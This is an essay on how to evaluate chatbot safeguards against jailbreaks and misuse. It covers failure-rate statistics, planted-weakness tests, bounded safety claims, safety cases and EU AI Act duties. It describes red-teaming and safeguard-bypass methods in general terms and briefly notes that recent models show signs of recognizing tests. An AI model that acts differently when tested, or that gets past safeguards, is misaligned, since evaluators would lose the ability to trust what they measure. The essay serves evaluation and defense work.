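For most claims about a chatbot, the evidence will have to come from tests. Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, and testers try 300 inputs chosen independently at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

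*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would get through all 300 less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials closely approximates this bound, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

A 1% bound still allows 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure. If the judge recognizes only 75% of them, about the rate implied by Mu's figures for the JailbreakBench judge, the bound rises to 1.3%.

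A more serious limit is that the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose one style of prompt always defeats the model but accounts for only one in 100,000 prompts in the pool. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt, and a sample of 30,000 has a 26% chance. The average failure rate in the pool is tiny, but an attacker who discovers the style will succeed every time.

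Real tests show the same gap between the average and the worst case. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that AISI's evaluations of 22 models identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviors in 1.8 million attempts. That is a rate of about 3.4%, yet every model was vulnerable.

Counting attackers instead of prompts makes the statistics more useful. If 20 testers each spend 40 hours on a model and none succeeds, the same formula gives 95% confidence that no more than 14% of similar people would succeed in 40 hours. This accounts for testers adapting their attacks to the model. But it treats the testers as a random sample of the attackers who matter, and paid testers probably aren't one. The bound is also loose. If 14% of attackers could succeed, another 20 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one jailbreak, which they could then share.

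### Planting a weakness to test the attack

A clean result means little if the attack was too weak to find adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof by pointing to one mistake, without disproving the theorem. But critics of a defense have usually had to produce working adversarial examples, which is more like disproving the theorem. Zimmermann and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the designers and have everyone assume that a defense isn't robust until a sound evaluation shows otherwise.

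Their planted-weakness test has four steps for each image:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, most of them well inside the limit ε and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. Run the copies through the defended network and record the values just before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the inner copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. Each copy at the limit is now an adversarial example.
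4. Run the designers' own attack on this modified network.

An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. Every image has one within the allowed changes, so any miss is a failure of the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack does. If random changes succeed nearly as often, either the test is too easy or the attack is poor.

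Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In both, the attack has to find a change that flips the label. The change must also escape the detector in one version and set it off in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

Of the 13 evaluations, 11 failed the test, including two of defenses that nobody had broken before. The test directly revealed the flaws in both evaluations. The attack used on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases, because the evaluation code let part of the network change during the attack. After that was fixed and the attack was given more steps, it found the weakness in every case, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60% to 1% or less. The attack used on a detector by Yang and colleagues did not account for the detector, and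 scored 26% and 63% on the test for the two versions. A new attack scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was designed to change whatever label the model had given, so it sometimes corrected a wrong one. The test couldn't detect this because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test also wrongly failed four improved attacks that had broken the defenses they targeted.

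The same idea could work for language models. Carlini and colleagues did something similar in 2023, when they tested text attacks on problems with known solutions. An evaluator could train a copy of a chatbot to give in to ten kinds of prompt, then count how many of them are found by a red team, the people hired to attack it. Suppose the team finds eight of the ten and no other weaknesses. If unplanted weaknesses are just as easy to find, and the team finds each one independently, it would miss a single unplanted weakness 20% of the time and miss both of two 4% of the time. This method is limited because evaluators can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of.

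### What a bounded claim should state

Safety claims have no standard form. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, does not recommend any combination of safeguards as the most effective, because measuring how well they resist new attacks is still a research problem.

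A developer can still make a claim that is precise enough to check, if it states:

- the threat model, including what counts as a success for the attacker
- the attackers' access to the system and knowledge of its safeguards
- their budget of time, money and queries
- their skill and experience
- the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refuse
- an expiry date
- the events that would require a new test before then

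The false-refusal rate belongs on the list because a model that refuses everything will pass any jailbreak test. GovAI adds that developers should report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms, and should also report how well the model performs once someone has bypassed the safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state whether they tested for a typical user, a specialist or a malicious user.

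Here is a weak claim about an imaginary chatbot:

> Independent experts have rigorously tested our assistant with over 10,000 jailbreak prompts. It blocked 99.9% of them and is certified safe.

And here is a sound claim about the same chatbot:

> This claim covers version 3 of our assistant on the public chat service. In March, 20 paid testers each spent 40 hours looking for one method that would get usable answers to at least eight of ten dangerous chemistry questions. Each tester had previously broken the safeguards of a commercial model. They had a description of our safeguards, accounts exempt from bans and $5,000 each for automated attacks, but no access to the model's weights. None succeeded, and the best method got three usable answers. The testers also found nine of ten weaknesses that we had planted in a copy of the model. Our safeguards wrongly refused 100 of 50,000 ordinary conversations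 (0.2%). This claim does not cover prompt injection, fine-tuned versions or attackers with larger budgets. It expires on September 30. We will retest sooner if we change the model or its safeguards, if a new attack works on a similar system, or if anyone reports a method that gets more than three usable answers.

The weak claim sounds better, but it implies that about ten prompts worked, and an attacker may need only one. It also leaves out where the prompts came from. If they were a static attack set, the result is almost no evidence about new attacks.

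The sound claim allows for safeguards that leak a little, and its 20 testers support only the 14% bound calculated above. But a critic could refute it by finding a method that meets the stated conditions and gets eight answers. The full report should also name the exact software used for any automated attacks, since Cinà and colleagues found that two versions of the same attack can differ enormously in strength.

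### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

Even a sound claim about testers and hours doesn't establish whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety case is meant to address that question with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps in which developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or check it.

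*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for a hypothetical developer. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. Three claims support it: the only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one particular route to harm, the safeguards and procedures keep that danger below the threshold, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

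To gather the evidence, a red team first tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Banning accounts would interrupt the testers, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time it would take to get a new one. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace an account.

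An "uplift model" turns the extra time into an estimate of risk:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*T*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, *T* is the time an attacker is willing to spend, and *p*(*T*) is the chance of success after that time. The safeguards don't change what the attacker needs to learn, only how long it takes. If someone makes *r* requests, at *Q* requests per week, and needs an extra time *E*(*r*) to get past the safeguards, then:

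*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

*p*₀ is the chance of success with an unprotected model and *p*₁ the chance with safeguards.

Suppose ten people a year attempt some attack. With an unprotected model, someone who spends ten weeks on it has a 5% chance of success, and someone who spends less has none. If 40% of them would spend ten weeks, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.2 a year. Now suppose safeguards add 20 weeks to the work required, and only 2% would spend 30 weeks. The expected number falls to 0.01 a year. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

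The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are. If 8% of attackers, rather than 2%, would spend 30 weeks, the risk is four times as high. Red-teaming can't show which figure is right, so the developer has to ask experts. Much of the rest of the argument also relies on expert judgment, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions are false, though a developer can choose them to err on the safe side, and they call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

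Some of the evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use rests partly on the view that language models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. That view was reasonable in 2025, but a developer would need new evidence for it now that models such as GPT-6 Astra show signs of recognizing tests.

### Can a safety case turn a failed search into assurance?

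One objection to safety cases is that they treat a failed attack as a measurement of safety. If the best tester finds nothing in 200 hours, the next jailbreak might take 201 hours or 20,000. The developer has to extrapolate from the testers' results, but a smooth curve through them can't predict a universal jailbreak, which would suddenly unlock nearly every request. For example, people mostly failed to break Constitutional Classifiers, but AISI's cheap automated attack later succeeded.

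Clymer and colleagues anticipate this problem. In their example, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks after release, including on black markets, and the developer pays people who report them. Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden failure of every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because a novice's attempt is slow. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, before the risk would cross the threshold.

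This is a good answer for slow harms, but the month begins only when the developer notices the jailbreak, so criminals who keep a method secret could use up the three months before then. Clymer and colleagues also accept that the approach is hard to justify when a few answers can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

The objection is therefore strongest against a safety case that depends on the red team having been right. A reviewer can check for this dependence by assuming that the safeguards fail completely on the day of release and asking how long the rest of the argument still holds. If it fails immediately, the case rests only on the red team's failure to find an attack. The structure still makes weak steps easier to find, because a critic can dispute a single numbered claim. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute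 presents the example as one path among several and says that developers have to keep revising a safety case as threats change.

### Automated attack research as a minimum test

*Claudini* proposes making attack research by AI agents "the minimum bar for defense evaluation," which would help with the incentive problem. Designers now decide how hard to attack their own defenses, but a reviewer could run the same agents with the same budget on every defense. Developers could also repeat the test cheaply after each update.

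An automated search that fails to break a defense doesn't prove the defense is safe. The agent may have failed because it had trouble with the programming, as often happened in AutoAdvExBench, and it can miss weaknesses that people find. Many outside evaluators would also lack the white-box access that the agents in *Claudini* had. And if everyone used one fixed agent, designers would soon learn to build defenses that it can't break.

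The proposal makes sense if surviving the agents' attacks is strictly a minimum requirement. A safety claim shouldn't be certified if the agents break the defense, and a defense that survives should still go on to human testers. Before testing a defense, the agents should have to find planted weaknesses. A report should name the AI model, its budget and the library of earlier attacks it could use, since the strength of the test depends on all three.

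### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention adversarial examples by name. Its *Article 15* (European Commission) requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that act as safety components of regulated products, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The required protections include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

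The article sets no numerical threshold for any of this. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare its accuracy under attack. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

In Article 15 of the EU AI Act, robustness mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while attacks come under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models, and tries to connect the legal terms with those used in machine learning. One difficulty in the Act's wording is that the cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use or outputs. That describes prompt injection well but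 jailbreaking less clearly, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a customer with a valid account.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the rules in July 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the change.

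The law presumes that a system conforming to those standards meets the matching requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, which doesn't carry the same presumption.

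A newer duty relates more closely to jailbreaks. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's amendment has banned AI systems made to generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions. According to the recitals, which explain the law, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must allow for foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards and respond to reports that someone has done so.

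This standard is more realistic than requiring that no jailbreak exist. But somebody will have to decide which kinds of circumvention were foreseeable, and the long record of published attacks will make it hard for a provider to claim it didn't foresee a well-known one.

### Who may act as evaluator

Under the AI Act, the outside evaluators are mostly notified bodies, organizations that EU member states designate to check products against the law. A high-risk system doesn't always need one. If the law for a product lets its manufacturer rely on harmonized standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains AI. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires of a system that the EU's AI Office supervises.

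Bodies that already check products under other laws may also assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends about six months before the duties for such products begin, so bodies that want to continue will have to apply for designation under the AI Act. Even specialist reviewers have often failed to design adaptive attacks, and experience certifying machinery or medical devices doesn't guarantee that an assessor can design one.

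A system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This could become a loophole if those declarations cover ordinary software flaws but don't deal thoroughly with attacks on the model itself.

Government institutes have so far avoided certifying AI systems as safe. In Britain, techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI didn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". In the United States, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes independent tests on data that developers haven't seen. Hiding the questions stops developers from training on them, but the tests still measure performance on a fixed set of inputs, not against an attacker who adapts.

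Private evaluators need enough access to test a model both with and without its safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other evaluators. It tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. These measurements correspond to different parts of a safety case, and an evaluator who has only the public product can't make the second one.

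Evaluators still depend largely on the developer's cooperation for access, and there is no settled procedure for acting on what they find. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that when people feared in 2026 that someone could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, US officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. With a bounded claim and retest triggers, both sides could have checked whether the reported bypass met the stated definition of a success and whether it required a new test or a suspension.
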